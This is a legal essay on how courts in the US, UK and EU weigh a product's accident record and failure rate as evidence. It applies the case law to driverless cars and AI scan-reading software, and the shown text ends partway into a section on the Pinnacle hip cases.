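Long before AI, manufacturers wanted to tell juries that they had sold thousands of a machine without an injury. Some courts banned such evidence outright. Arizona did so until *Jones v. Pak-Mor Manufacturing* (1985), a suit over a garbage truck. The state's supreme court decided to allow the evidence if the maker first laid a foundation for it, but upheld the exclusion of Pak-Mor's evidence because the company had not done so.

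The leading federal decision is *Forrest v. Beloit* (2005), from the Third Circuit Court of Appeals. Paul Forrest injured his hand at a paper mill in a gloss calender, a machine with rollers that finish the surface of paper. The mill had run the same calender for decades. Beloit, its maker, kept no records of accidents or safety complaints, so its lawyer asked two long-serving mill workers, who said they knew of no similar accident. He then told the jury that Forrest's was "the only accident we know of, in thirty-six years". The appeals court ordered a new trial. Beloit had sold many of these machines, and nobody could say what had happened on the others.

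Drawing on earlier cases, the court identified three things a defendant usually has to show:

- **Similarity:** the record concerns substantially identical products used in similar circumstances.
- **Breadth:** the court knows how many units the maker sold and how much people used them.
- **Awareness:** the maker would probably have heard of earlier accidents if there had been any.

The requirement exists because a clean record can mislead in several ways, most of which the Third Circuit took from the Arizona opinion. A witness may not have heard of an accident. The plaintiff can rebut a general claim of safety only with specific accidents, which are hard to find if the maker kept no files. Even a dangerous product has a clean record until it first injures someone. And a record without injuries does not show how many people narrowly escaped injury.

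Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result and criticized the questioning more sharply. Beloit's lawyer had asked one of the workers only about accidents in which a hand went through the machine, and never asked whether he would have heard of accidents that happened while he was off duty. Crash statistics can have similar gaps. If a company counts only crashes in which an airbag opened, it will miss most pedestrian injuries, because hitting a pedestrian seldom sets off an airbag.

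Courts have admitted clean safety records covering very different numbers of units. The Third Circuit lists cases in which judges admitted them for 87 machines, 200 machines, 4,000 satellite dishes and nearly 1.9 million cars. In *Spino v. John S. Tilley Ladder Co.* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted one for more than 100,000 ladders because the company's president could testify that its claims log contained no earlier accident of the kind. By the rule of three, a record of no accidents among 87 machines is compatible with as many as one machine in 29 hurting somebody, while the bound for the ladders is about one in 33,000. The courts let juries hear both records and left the plaintiffs' lawyers to point out how little a record of 87 machines can prove.

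A manufacturer with good records can get them admitted as evidence quite easily. Matthew Harold fell from a ladder and broke two fingers when the bit of his hammer drill jammed in a concrete ceiling. Black & Decker offered databases of every call to its complaint hotline over thirteen months and every claim against it over twelve years. The trial judge excluded both, and the jury awarded Harold $492,548. *Harold v. Black & Decker U.S., Inc* (Roth, 2008) set the judgment aside. The decision follows *Moyer v. United Dominion Industries, Inc* (Fuentes, 2007), an appeal over factory workers' hand injuries, and holds that a comprehensive database of claims and lawsuits satisfies the requirement for admission when the company has sold thousands of functionally identical tools.

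A driverless car company would do well on breadth and awareness because its cars record every mile and most collisions. The maker of software that reads medical scans would do much worse, because it may never hear of a mistake if the software wrongly clears a scan and the patient then goes to another hospital or dies at home. A lack of complaints therefore proves very little about the software's safety.

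Similarity is hard to show for software. Courts have excluded clean records when a gunmaker could not show that all its shotguns had the same trigger mechanism, and when a forklift maker could not show that other users recharged their batteries the same way. An update that retrains a car's vision system could be a bigger change than a new trigger. A judge who took the word "identical" literally would exclude nearly every fleet record, because the software changes every few weeks. Courts would do better to ask whether the update affected the function that failed, and to require the maker to prove that it didn't.

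Software also weakens the old objection that a record without accidents can hide near misses. When a worker nearly lost a hand in a calender, there was no record of it, but a car can log every sudden swerve and every intervention by a passenger or remote operator. If a maker wants the jury to hear about millions of miles without a serious crash, the plaintiff can fairly ask for those logs.

These cases all concern records of zero failures. AI companies more often admit some failures but claim that humans would have had more. That comparison needs a foundation for both the AI figure and the human one. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, so a maker that counts all its own crashes but only the reported human ones will make its cars look worse than they are. Its cars may look better than they are if it compares their city driving in good weather with all human driving.

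### Earlier failures as the plaintiff's evidence

Plaintiffs face a similar rule when they want to prove that a product has hurt other people. In a 2014 appeal about a ladder, the Third Circuit repeated its rule that evidence of other accidents is irrelevant unless they happened in "substantially similar" circumstances. Courts generally apply this requirement strictly when the plaintiff uses the accidents to prove a defect, and more loosely when the plaintiff uses them only to show that the maker knew of a danger. Substantial similarity was an issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida about a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged.

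Courts may exclude evidence of a product's accident history, whichever side offers it. In *Lehmann v. Louisville Ladder Inc* (2022), a judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania excluded the injured man's evidence of earlier accidents on the same or similar scaffolds because he had not laid a foundation for it. The judge also excluded the company's evidence that there had been no earlier accidents on the same scaffold.

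The rules for AI are somewhat stricter for plaintiffs than for makers. The maker of a self-driving car may cite an average over a billion miles of all kinds of driving, while a plaintiff who wants to mention one earlier crash may have to show that it involved similar lighting, the same road layout and the same software version. If a judge admits the average, the plaintiff should arguably be able to show which crashes went into it, because the maker made the whole record relevant by relying on it.

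### The driver's clean record and the software's

Suppose a driverless taxi and a human driver collide at a junction, and each side says the other ran a red light. An American jury will almost certainly not hear that the human driver has gone thirty years without an accident. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow in substance, bars using evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. According to the rule's official note, such evidence proves little and tempts juries to reward good people and punish bad ones.

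Rule 406 contains an exception for habit. A habit is a regular response to a specific, repeated situation, such as always stopping at a particular railroad crossing. General carefulness is too broad to count as a habit.

Rule 404 applies to a "person", so its text does not cover software. Its reasoning applies only in part, because jurors are unlikely to favor a taxi's computer for having a good character, but they may give too much weight to a very large number. A program also behaves far more regularly than a person, so a record of how it handled thousands of red lights is more like evidence of a habit than of a reputation for care.

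How a court treats the record should probably depend on why the maker offers it. If the claim is that the design was defective, the record is evidence about the design, and the rules on the absence of accidents fit well. Similarly, when an injured person sues an employer for putting a dangerous driver on the road, courts admit the driver's record because it bears on what the employer should have known. But if the maker uses its fleet record to prove that this taxi did not run this light, it is asking for the inference that Rule 404 bars for a human driver. The taxi's cameras would usually settle that question anyway, and a judge could exclude the record for that purpose under Rule 403, which covers evidence whose power to mislead or prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

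### Experts, Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

A company normally presents its safety figures through an expert witness. Federal judges check the expert's method under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. Among other things, they may ask whether anyone has tested the method and what its known or potential error rate is. This is the error rate of the expert's technique, so a product's 98 percent accuracy does not help meet the *Daubert* standard. The maker's statistician has to show that the study behind the 98 percent figure was sound.

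The wording of Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, became stricter in December 2023. The party offering the expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury. Under the amended rule, if a statistician offers results from version 3 of a scan reader in a case about version 5, the judge should require a reliable reason for thinking the results apply rather than leave that question to the jury.

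Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI's output without an expert. For instance, the hospital might run the patient's scan through a second program and have a technician testify that it also found no bleed. In May 2025, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted 8 to 1 to publish for comment a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as an expert's opinion. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's own example was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

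The committee rewrote the draft after receiving comments. Under the new version, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, and Furman's example is "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". A reliability figure could then help get a machine's conclusion before the jury even if nobody can explain how the machine reached it. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the system was tested in sufficiently similar circumstances and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. They should also consider warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable because it came from a machine.

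The rule would not govern the maker's crash statistics or trial results, which are not AI output. Still, its questions are worth asking about any reliability figure, and a judge can already ask most of them under Rule 702. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes the new rule because it considers the existing rules on experts sufficient. Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties are already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

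On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the revised draft and to consult technology experts in the fall. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, written ahead of that October symposium, says the symposium's purpose is to find out whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In the meantime, federal judges can apply the general rules on relevance and authenticity to AI output offered without an expert. The authenticity rule requires evidence that a process gives accurate results, but the party offering the output needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does,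 which is much less than Rule 702 requires of an expert.

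## Judging the whole record or the single failure

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits the plaintiff, and the judge lets the jury hear that the company's cars crash half as often as human drivers. Legal scholars disagree about whether that fleet record should decide her case or have almost no bearing on it.

### One driver for the whole fleet

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made the main argument for relying on the whole record. Courts judge human drivers one crash at a time because drivers differ from one another, but a driverless fleet runs on a single operating system, which in effect drives every car. When the system works as designed and a car still crashes, Geistfeld thinks courts should look at how the whole fleet drives, regardless of the circumstances of the crash. A maker would satisfy its duty to design the system reasonably safely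 if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. He presents this level as certainly enough rather than a minimum, so a maker with a smaller advantage could still argue that its design is reasonable.

Geistfeld wants a clear standard because he believes uncertainty about liability is delaying cars that would save lives. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023), a survey of his proposal, lists questions that makers cannot currently answer, such as how many miles they must test and on what kinds of road. Geistfeld wants the federal car safety regulator to answer them.

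The doubling matters because the average driver sets a low standard. Human crash figures include people who were drunk, asleep or reading their phones, and negligence law would hold most of them liable. A car that only matched the average would drive worse than a careful person. The doubling also allows for some error in the comparison, though perhaps not enough. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. Cars tested mainly on safe roads could therefore seem twice as safe as human drivers without driving any better.

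By the rule of three, proving the doubling before sale would also require a fleet to drive about 550 million miles without a death, twice the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for matching human drivers. For injuries the distance is about 7.8 million miles, which is feasible, but a fleet exactly twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of covering it without injuring anyone. The maker would need either a much safer car or a longer test that allows for some injuries.

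Geistfeld would still allow several claims against the maker. It would remain strictly liable when hardware breaks, when a programming error makes the system malfunction and, with some qualification, when a hacker interferes. It would be liable for negligence if it failed to treat its customers and bystanders equally when designing the car. It would also have to warn buyers that even a properly working system will sometimes crash. Since every car in the fleet drives the same way, insurers could calculate one yearly premium for that risk, and the maker could give the warning by disclosing the premium, though a pedestrian would never see it.

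Much then depends on what counts as a malfunction. If the software fails to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle, her lawyer will call that a programming error, for which the maker is strictly liable. The maker will reply that the system worked as designed but wasn't perfect. If the system learned to drive from data, there may be no faulty line of code to settle the question. If courts treat most coding errors as design defects, as Robertson expects, Geistfeld's rule would protect the maker from liability for many of them.

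### The care a human driver owes

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver", so that an injured person could sue the maker for negligent driving by its software, much as she would sue a human driver. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) defines the standard as the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. A car that runs a red light and hits someone in a crosswalk fails that standard, no matter how well the rest of the fleet has driven.

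Koopman and Widen argue that the law already judges people by the single failure rather than the whole record. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A driver with a perfect forty-year record who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is still responsible for it. The record may reduce the punishment, but it does not affect whether the driver was at fault.

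They also expect ordinary negligence claims to be cheaper. A pedestrian with a broken wrist could use a video to prove that the car ran the light. A design defect claim would require software experts, who could easily charge more than the injury is worth. The maker would keep the same defenses as a human driver, so a court could reduce the pedestrian's damages if she had stepped out carelessly.

On Geistfeld's reasoning, though, a computer's mistakes differ from a person's. A careful driver may miss a red light in a moment of distraction, and the mistake reveals little about how she will drive tomorrow. Software that misses a light in certain conditions will probably miss it whenever those conditions recur. Its mistake is part of a driving policy, and it seems fair to judge a policy by all its results. But the plaintiff can use the same fact to argue that a mistake every car in the fleet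 would make is more serious than one driver's lapse, and that the maker can correct it everywhere at once.

*Better Than Whom?*, an essay on automated driving in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that engineers need to know in advance what reasonable driving is. If courts decide this only after each crash, they can treat any crash as proof that the car should have been more careful. This objection has some force when a car faces an unusual hazard, but it is much weaker for the failures that trouble Koopman and Widen most, such as running a red light, because the traffic code already prohibits that.

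An October 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how much the choice of standard can matter. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, compares each step with what a person would have done. The robotaxi could have stopped before hitting her only by reacting faster than an alert human. But no reasonable driver would have started moving again with her under the car.

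Under the computer driver standard, Cruise would probably have been liable for dragging the woman but perhaps not for the first impact. Under the risk-utility test, she might have recovered for the impact too, if her experts could show that a feasible change would have made the car brake sooner. Holding a machine to a human standard can therefore be too lenient on its maker when the machine could have done better than a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct how they responded after a collision, and *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the recall as confirmation that the safety design was defective. Cruise settled with the woman on confidential terms.

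Courts may not need a new legal category. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), submitted to a Senate committee, treats the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles as their drivers. On this view, a company drives through its software and remote staff, so a court could ask whether the company drove carelessly.

### Risk shifted onto particular people

An average can improve while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen cite another researcher's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In another essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school crosswalk by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman stresses that nothing so extreme is likely. Still,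 few people would consider the 30,000 lives saved an adequate answer to the children's parents.

Geistfeld's proposal partly addresses this problem, because a maker that favors its customers over bystanders can still be liable. It is less clear whether a maker would be liable if it tried to treat everyone alike but its cars were worse at noticing children or wheelchair users.

The average can also reflect the safety benefits of parts of the car other than the driving software. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking. The driving software makes these cars more dangerous than the same cars with a person driving, but the fleet still does better than older cars without the braking system. They call this a risk subsidy. A plaintiff could try to argue that the same car without the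 driving software was a safer alternative design.

Koopman proposes several minimum requirements. A fleet would have to be at least as safe as human drivers on average, obey traffic laws, and avoid substantially increasing the danger to any identifiable group. Better results on one requirement could not make up for failing another. Koopman accepts, though, that people might judge single crashes more leniently if the data showed that robotaxis were 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers.

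Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in crashes, made a similar proposal in June 2026. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, the group wants automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse in any single operating domain, before companies deploy them at full scale. This is a condition for full-scale deployment, not a rule about damages, but a court could borrow the idea by asking how the fleet performs around people in the plaintiff's position, such as cyclists at night. Narrower categories include fewer crashes, however, so their confidence intervals are wider.

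### The next available improvement

Because the risk-utility test and Hand's formula both ask about the next improvement, a comparison with human drivers may be beside the point.

Suppose a company's driverless shuttles make 100,000 trips a year and complete 98 percent of them as specified. The other 2,000 trips go wrong, usually because the shuttle brakes hard for no reason, and 1 percent of those failures injure a passenger, which makes 20 injuries a year. At $50,000 each, the yearly loss is $1 million. An alert that gave passengers a moment to hold on would halve the number of injuries and save $500,000 a year. Although the shuttles are 98 percent reliable either way, the company is negligent if it leaves out the alert when it costs $300,000 a year, but can reasonably do without it at $800,000.

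Suppose human drivers would have injured 40 passengers on the same trips. That makes the shuttles twice as safe. If testing had shown this before they entered service, the design would pass Geistfeld's rule without the $300,000 alert, and about ten people a year would suffer injuries that Hand's formula would have required the company to prevent. Geistfeld also wants the regulator to require software updates when safety problems appear after sale, which might eventually add the alert, but passengers injured before then would have no claim over the design.

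A good record still helps a company under Hand's formula. As a system gets safer, the next improvement has less harm to prevent, so the company can more often justify doing without it. Once the company has installed the alert, the yearly loss is $500,000. Another $300,000 device that halved the remaining injuries would save only $250,000, so the company could leave it out.

*The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) predicts that makers will usually lose when they argue that their cars are safer than conventional ones, because the dispute will be about whether the maker could have made the car safer still. After a crash, the plaintiff's expert can nearly always describe a change that would have prevented it, and its cost will seem small compared with a death. Although the maker is in principle judged only on what it knew when it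 built the car, Marchant and Lindor expect knowledge gained from the crash to influence the verdict.

General Motors relied on its trucks' whole record in the 1990s, when plaintiffs claimed that fuel tanks mounted outside the frame on some of its pickups made fires more likely in side impacts. The company replied that the trucks did at least as well as most vehicles across all kinds of crashes, and that moving the tanks to the rear would have increased the danger in other collisions. The argument had little effect on juries. One in Georgia awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although a state appeals court later set the verdict aside.

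Judges have also kept comparisons of this kind from juries. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, they generally excluded figures comparing the vehicles' risks with those of snowmobiles or motorcycles, unless the plaintiff had raised accident statistics first. The maker of a driverless taxi has a better argument for admitting a comparison with human drivers, because its cars do the same job on the same streets.

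A court can fairly compare a design with an improved version only if it counts all the effects of the change. A more sensitive pedestrian detector might also make the car brake for shadows, and some drivers behind would then hit it. Marchant and Lindor accept that the maker has a much stronger argument when the danger was hard to foresee or fix and came from a tradeoff inherent in the safer technology.

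Simulation could make such tradeoffs easier to check. An engineer could rerun the crash with the proposed change, then thousands of ordinary trips to see what else the change affected. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, wants the federal regulator to use the industry's data tracking and simulation tools to keep adapting its safety rules. Plaintiffs would probably need access to the maker's simulator to test a proposed change this way in court.

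### Paying without proof of fault

In 2019, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a manufacturer-financed fund for people injured by highly automated vehicles, which would avoid most of this argument. The fund would largely replace lawsuits over bodily injury and would start once a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated. A claimant would have to show only that the injury arose from the operation of such a vehicle. A reliability figure would therefore not affect anyone's right to payment, though a safer fleet would produce fewer claims.

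In 2026 the Utah Legislature passed the *Autonomous Systems Amendments*, a bill with a much smaller no-fault payment. A person hurt by a vehicle that was driving itself can recover up to $100,000, including costs and fees, from its owner or the company that dispatched it, without proving negligence or a defect. The claimant must show that the automated system was engaged and was a proximate cause of the injury. Anyone who recovers the payment gives up every other civil claim over the accident.

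Someone with worse injuries can bring a product liability claim instead, but has to prove a defect. The bill bars negligence claims against makers and developers of fully driverless systems, so it rules out the kind of suit Koopman and Widen want. A person with losses of $150,000 might well take the capped payment, since experts for a product claim could cost more than the difference. These provisions are set to expire in July 2030.

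In the spring of 2026 Missouri lawmakers considered a bill closer to Koopman and Widen's approach. It would have assigned liability for negligent operation as well as product defects. The Reason Foundation, a free-market research group, opposed the bill in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), arguing that nobody had shown the existing rules to be inadequate and that courts could adapt them as cases arose.

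### Whether liability keeps safer systems off the road

Marchant and Lindor worry that liability could discourage companies from selling a system that would save lives. In the shuttle example, human drivers would have caused $2 million of injuries a year, and the drivers' insurers would have paid for most of them. The shuttles cut that to $1 million, but their maker may have to pay all of it, up from almost nothing.

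The maker could recover that money by charging $10 more per trip, and its customers would still pay less overall if they no longer had to pay $20 per trip to insure human drivers. Marchant and Lindor doubt that this would fully work, because consumers undervalue products that reduce future risks. That is plausible for a family choosing a car, but less so for a taxi or shuttle company, which insures a whole fleet and can compare the two costs directly.

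Estimates of the liability burden differ. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, concluded from earlier vehicle cases that makers are "rightfully concerned". Smith calculated in 2017 that product liability costs for automated driving would be large, "but not extraordinarily so". Dolan (2015), in *Shaping liability in the driverless car era*, quotes a prediction in a 2009 RAND report that lower insurance costs would encourage drivers and insurers to adopt the technology. That prediction was about drivers' liability, though, and Marchant and Lindor cite the same report for their concern about manufacturers.

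Events since then count against the strongest versions of the argument. By April 2026, according to the Reason Foundation, driverless vehicles had driven more than 200 million miles in commercial service in the United States, and dozens of states had authorized automated vehicles without special liability rules. Pankey notes that leading manufacturers have volunteered to accept liability for crashes their automated vehicles cause. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but Pankey mentions financial losses and bad publicity among the likely reasons. None of this shows how much faster the industry would have grown with less liability.

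Liability has threatened the supply of useful products before. Congress limited suits over childhood vaccines in 1986 because it feared manufacturers would stop making them. In 1994 it barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, after warnings that makers could go bankrupt. Lawmakers acted in response to trouble in those industries, and driverless car companies have not yet shown that they face comparable trouble.

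Marchant and Lindor acknowledge that protection from liability also weakens the incentive to make small improvements. If a statute excused the shuttle company because its shuttles were twice as safe as human drivers, the company could save $300,000 a year by leaving out the alert, while its passengers would suffer another $500,000 of injuries. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association with a financial interest in the question, argued in *Driven to Safety* (2017) that strict liability would push makers to build the safest vehicles they can.

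The shuttle figures partly support the association. A company that had to pay for every injury would spend $1 million a year without the alert and $800,000 with it, so it would install the alert. If the alert itself cost $800,000, the company would spend $1.3 million with it, so it would leave the alert out. These are the same choices Hand's formula requires, but no one would have to prove in court what the alert would have achieved. A cap like Utah's weakens the incentive to prevent the worst injuries, because the company pays no more than $100,000 unless the injured person can prove a defect.

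## Failure rates in court: blood, smear tests, pacemakers and hips

The closest precedents for the scan reader's 98 percent figure are British and EU cases in which judges had to decide what a known failure rate proves about infected blood, misread smear tests, pacemakers and artificial hips.

All but one of these cases applied the Consumer Protection Act 1987 or the 1985 European directive it implements. A new directive is now replacing the 1985 one in the EU. Under the Act, a product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the judge decides what the public is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than people actually expect. The Act does not sort defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. It gives makers a *development risks defense*, which covers defects that nobody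 could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

### Infected blood

In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (High Court, 2001), 114 people sued the authorities that had supplied them with blood infected with hepatitis C. Only a small percentage of units carried the virus. When the authorities supplied the blood, they knew that some units would infect patients, but they had no test to identify which ones.

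Mr Justice Burton rejected the authorities' argument that the public could not expect a level of safety that nobody could achieve. According to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, a law firm's summary, he did not accept unavoidability as a relevant circumstance. He also rejected the development risks defense, because the authorities knew about the risk even though they could not tell whether any particular bag of blood was infected.

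Burton compared each infected bag with the clean ones. He called a product "standard" if it performs as its producer intends, so an infected bag was non-standard. He also found that the public had never accepted the risk. Doctors knew about it but told only patients who asked, and very few did. The government decided not to appeal. A minister told Parliament that an appeal might have clarified the law but would have prolonged the claimants' uncertainty (Hansard, *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA*, 2001).

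On Burton's reasoning, publishing an error rate could even hurt the maker of the scan reader. It would show that the maker knew some readings would be wrong, so the maker could not use the development risks defense merely because it couldn't predict which ones.

A misread scan is probably not like an infected bag of blood, though. The patient could argue that each reading is a separate item and that hers was a bad one. The maker would reply that it supplied a program, and that every copy is identical and would have read the same scan the same way. Unless the hospital's copy was corrupted, the maker has the better argument, and a court would have to judge the program's design, which Burton did not have to do in the blood case.

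### Misread smears

Unlike the product cases, the case closest to the scan reader's work is a negligence claim about cancer screening. Sandra Penney, Helen Palmer and Lesley Cannon had four cervical smears between them from 1989 to 1992. Screeners at a hospital laboratory in Kent reported all four as negative. Each woman later developed cancer and had a hysterectomy. The trial judge found the screeners negligent, and the health authority appealed.

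Both sides accepted that even careful screeners miss some cancers. National standards published in 1996 expected screeners to detect 85 to 95 percent of abnormal smears. The Department of Health supported the appeal because it feared that the ruling would demand "unattainable standards of accuracy", according to *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999).

The authority relied on the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, under which a professional is usually not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way. Its experts testified that a competent screener at the time could have called these slides negative. The Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) broke the dispute into three questions:

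- What was there to see on the slide?
- Could a screener using reasonable care have failed to see it?
- Could a reasonably competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The first question is factual, so the judge must answer it even if distinguished experts disagree. The experts from both sides agreed that Penney's slide showed four or five groups of altered cells and was not normal. They also agreed that a screener should report a slide as negative only with "absolute confidence" and should send anything doubtful to a more senior colleague. A false alarm usually meant another smear, while a missed cancer could kill. The screener could not have been confident about Penney's slide, so calling it negative was careless. The authority lost on all four slides.

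The court saw no conflict between this result and the 5 to 15 percent miss rate. Some abnormal smears contain only a few altered cells, which a careful screener can overlook, while others contain obvious ones. The miss rate counts both kinds, so it can't show which kind a particular miss was. For the same reason, the court stressed that a patient does not prove negligence merely by showing that she developed cancer after a negative result.

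An official inquiry had found that the laboratory was badly managed and had been underdiagnosing abnormal smears. The trial judge treated those findings only as background, and said the hospital could have used evidence of an efficient laboratory in the same way. A hospital defending its scan reader could therefore probably mention the 98 percent figure, but the court would still look at the scan.

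According to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust [2020] EWHC 158 (QB)* (2020), an English High Court judge still considered himself bound by *Penney* in cases of "pure diagnosis", such as reading a scan, where there is no treatment decision to weigh. Ireland's Supreme Court later considered the phrase "absolute confidence" in another smear case. The Irish State Claims Agency told the Medical Independent that the court had reaffirmed the ordinary Irish test for professional negligence as the only one that applies.

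For the missed bleed, a radiologist could answer the first question by looking at the stored scan. The other two are harder because software can't be careful or careless. A court would have to apply them to the people who decided when the software could clear a scan by itself.

Suppose the software estimates the probability of a bleed on each scan and clears those below a threshold. With the invented costs used earlier ($30 for a radiologist's look, $400,000 for a bleed the look would have caught in time), a look is worth paying for when that probability exceeds about 1 in 13,000. If the software estimated a 1 in 100 chance of a bleed on the patient's scan and still cleared it, whoever chose the threshold would have trouble defending it, even if the software classifies 98 percent of all scans correctly.

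### Suspect pacemakers

In 2005 Boston Scientific's German company warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could gradually degrade and drain the battery early. The company recommended that doctors consider replacing the devices, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). German health insurers then sued for the cost of the replacements. Courthouse News notes that nobody had tested the patients' old pacemakers before they were destroyed. A companion case concerned implanted defibrillators with a faulty switch.

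The company argued that the insurers had to prove that each patient's own device was faulty. The suspect pacemakers were 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal ones, according to *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), a later English High Court case about artificial hips. In March 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a court could treat every device in such a group as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. According to EU Law Radar, the cost of surgery to replace a suspect pacemaker was also recoverable.

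The court treated the abnormal risk itself as the defect. Every patient in the group had that risk, since no one could tell a sound device from a faulty one while it was in the body. The insurers therefore did not have to prove that any particular seal had degraded, which distinguishes the verdict from one based on naked statistics, as in the blue bus example, though the two may look alike.

A low failure rate was therefore not a defense. If one normal pacemaker in 1,000 fails over some period, and suspect ones fail at 20 times that rate, one suspect pacemaker in 50 fails. The company could truthfully call the suspect group 98 percent reliable, yet every pacemaker in it would be legally defective.

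The ruling may not extend to every product. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, considered it limited to life-sustaining devices with a raised risk of early failure, though they noted that national courts might interpret it more broadly. An AI scan reader does not sustain life, but missing a brain bleed can be as deadly as a pacemaker failure.

If the ruling extends to software, a court would compare one version with another. Suppose an update makes the scan reader miss bleeds 20 times as often as before. Every hospital running the update would then have a defective product, including hospitals where it has not yet missed a bleed. An injured patient would still have to prove that the update caused her injury, but this would be fairly easy. If the update added misses without preventing any, the relative risk formula implies that it caused 19 of every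 20 misses.

### A broken hip stem

Anthony Wilkes had his left hip replaced in January 2007. Three years later, the steel stem in his thigh bone broke at the neck as he walked out of his kitchen. He sued the maker in the High Court (*Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd*, 2016). His engineer blamed a thread cut into the neck, whose grooves concentrated stress, and described several ways to make the neck stronger.

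DePuy had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this type and received 26 complaints of fractures, six of them at the neck. The 26 complaints amount to about 0.02 percent of the stems sold, but the judgment gives 0.195 percent, which is ten times too high. Some fractures may have gone unreported, which would make the true rate higher.

Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that the stem was not defective, and he disagreed with much of the reasoning in the blood case. He thought it circular to begin with the feature that injured the claimant, as Burton had, because a court must know what the defect is before it can ask whether the defect caused the injury. He also rejected any firm division between standard and non-standard products.

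In Hickinbottom's view, safety is always relative, since no effective medical product is free of risk. A judge may therefore consider a product's benefits and how easily its maker could have reduced the danger. The thread on the stem's neck let surgeons fit either a metal or a ceramic head. If hospitals had also stocked smooth stems, a surgeon might have put a ceramic head on one by mistake, and the head could have broken. He also took into account that a broken stem has relatively limited consequences, although the patient needs another unpleasant operation.

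He borrowed an example from DePuy's lawyer to explain what people are entitled to expect. A patient whose surgeon warns of a 1 percent chance of paralysis does not expect to be paralyzed. But if paralysis occurs and no one was careless, the patient was not entitled to expect to avoid it.

The leaflet packed with each stem warned surgeons about fatigue fractures. Although Wilkes himself seems not to have heard of the risk, Hickinbottom gave weight to the warning because patients can get such a product only through a surgeon, who is supposed to explain the risks. In the blood case, the doctors' knowledge of the risk had not helped the suppliers.

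The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The infected blood differed from the clean blood in the same supply, and the public did not know of the danger. Wilkes could not prove that his hip stem differed from the approved design, and the leaflet described exactly what happened to him.

A maker that tells hospitals how often its scan reader misses bleeds would therefore be in a stronger position under *Wilkes* than under the blood case, provided the warning described the relevant risk. Hickinbottom also treated the regulators' approval of the stem as "powerful evidence" that it was safe enough, though not as an automatic defense.

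### Counting failed hips

In *Gee*, 312 people sued DePuy over the Pinnacle, a hip replacement it launched in 2002. Their version had a metal ball that moved against a metal lining, and these parts shed tiny particles. In some patients, the immune system reacted to the metal and damaged the surrounding tissue, and they needed a revision, an operation to replace all or part of the implant.
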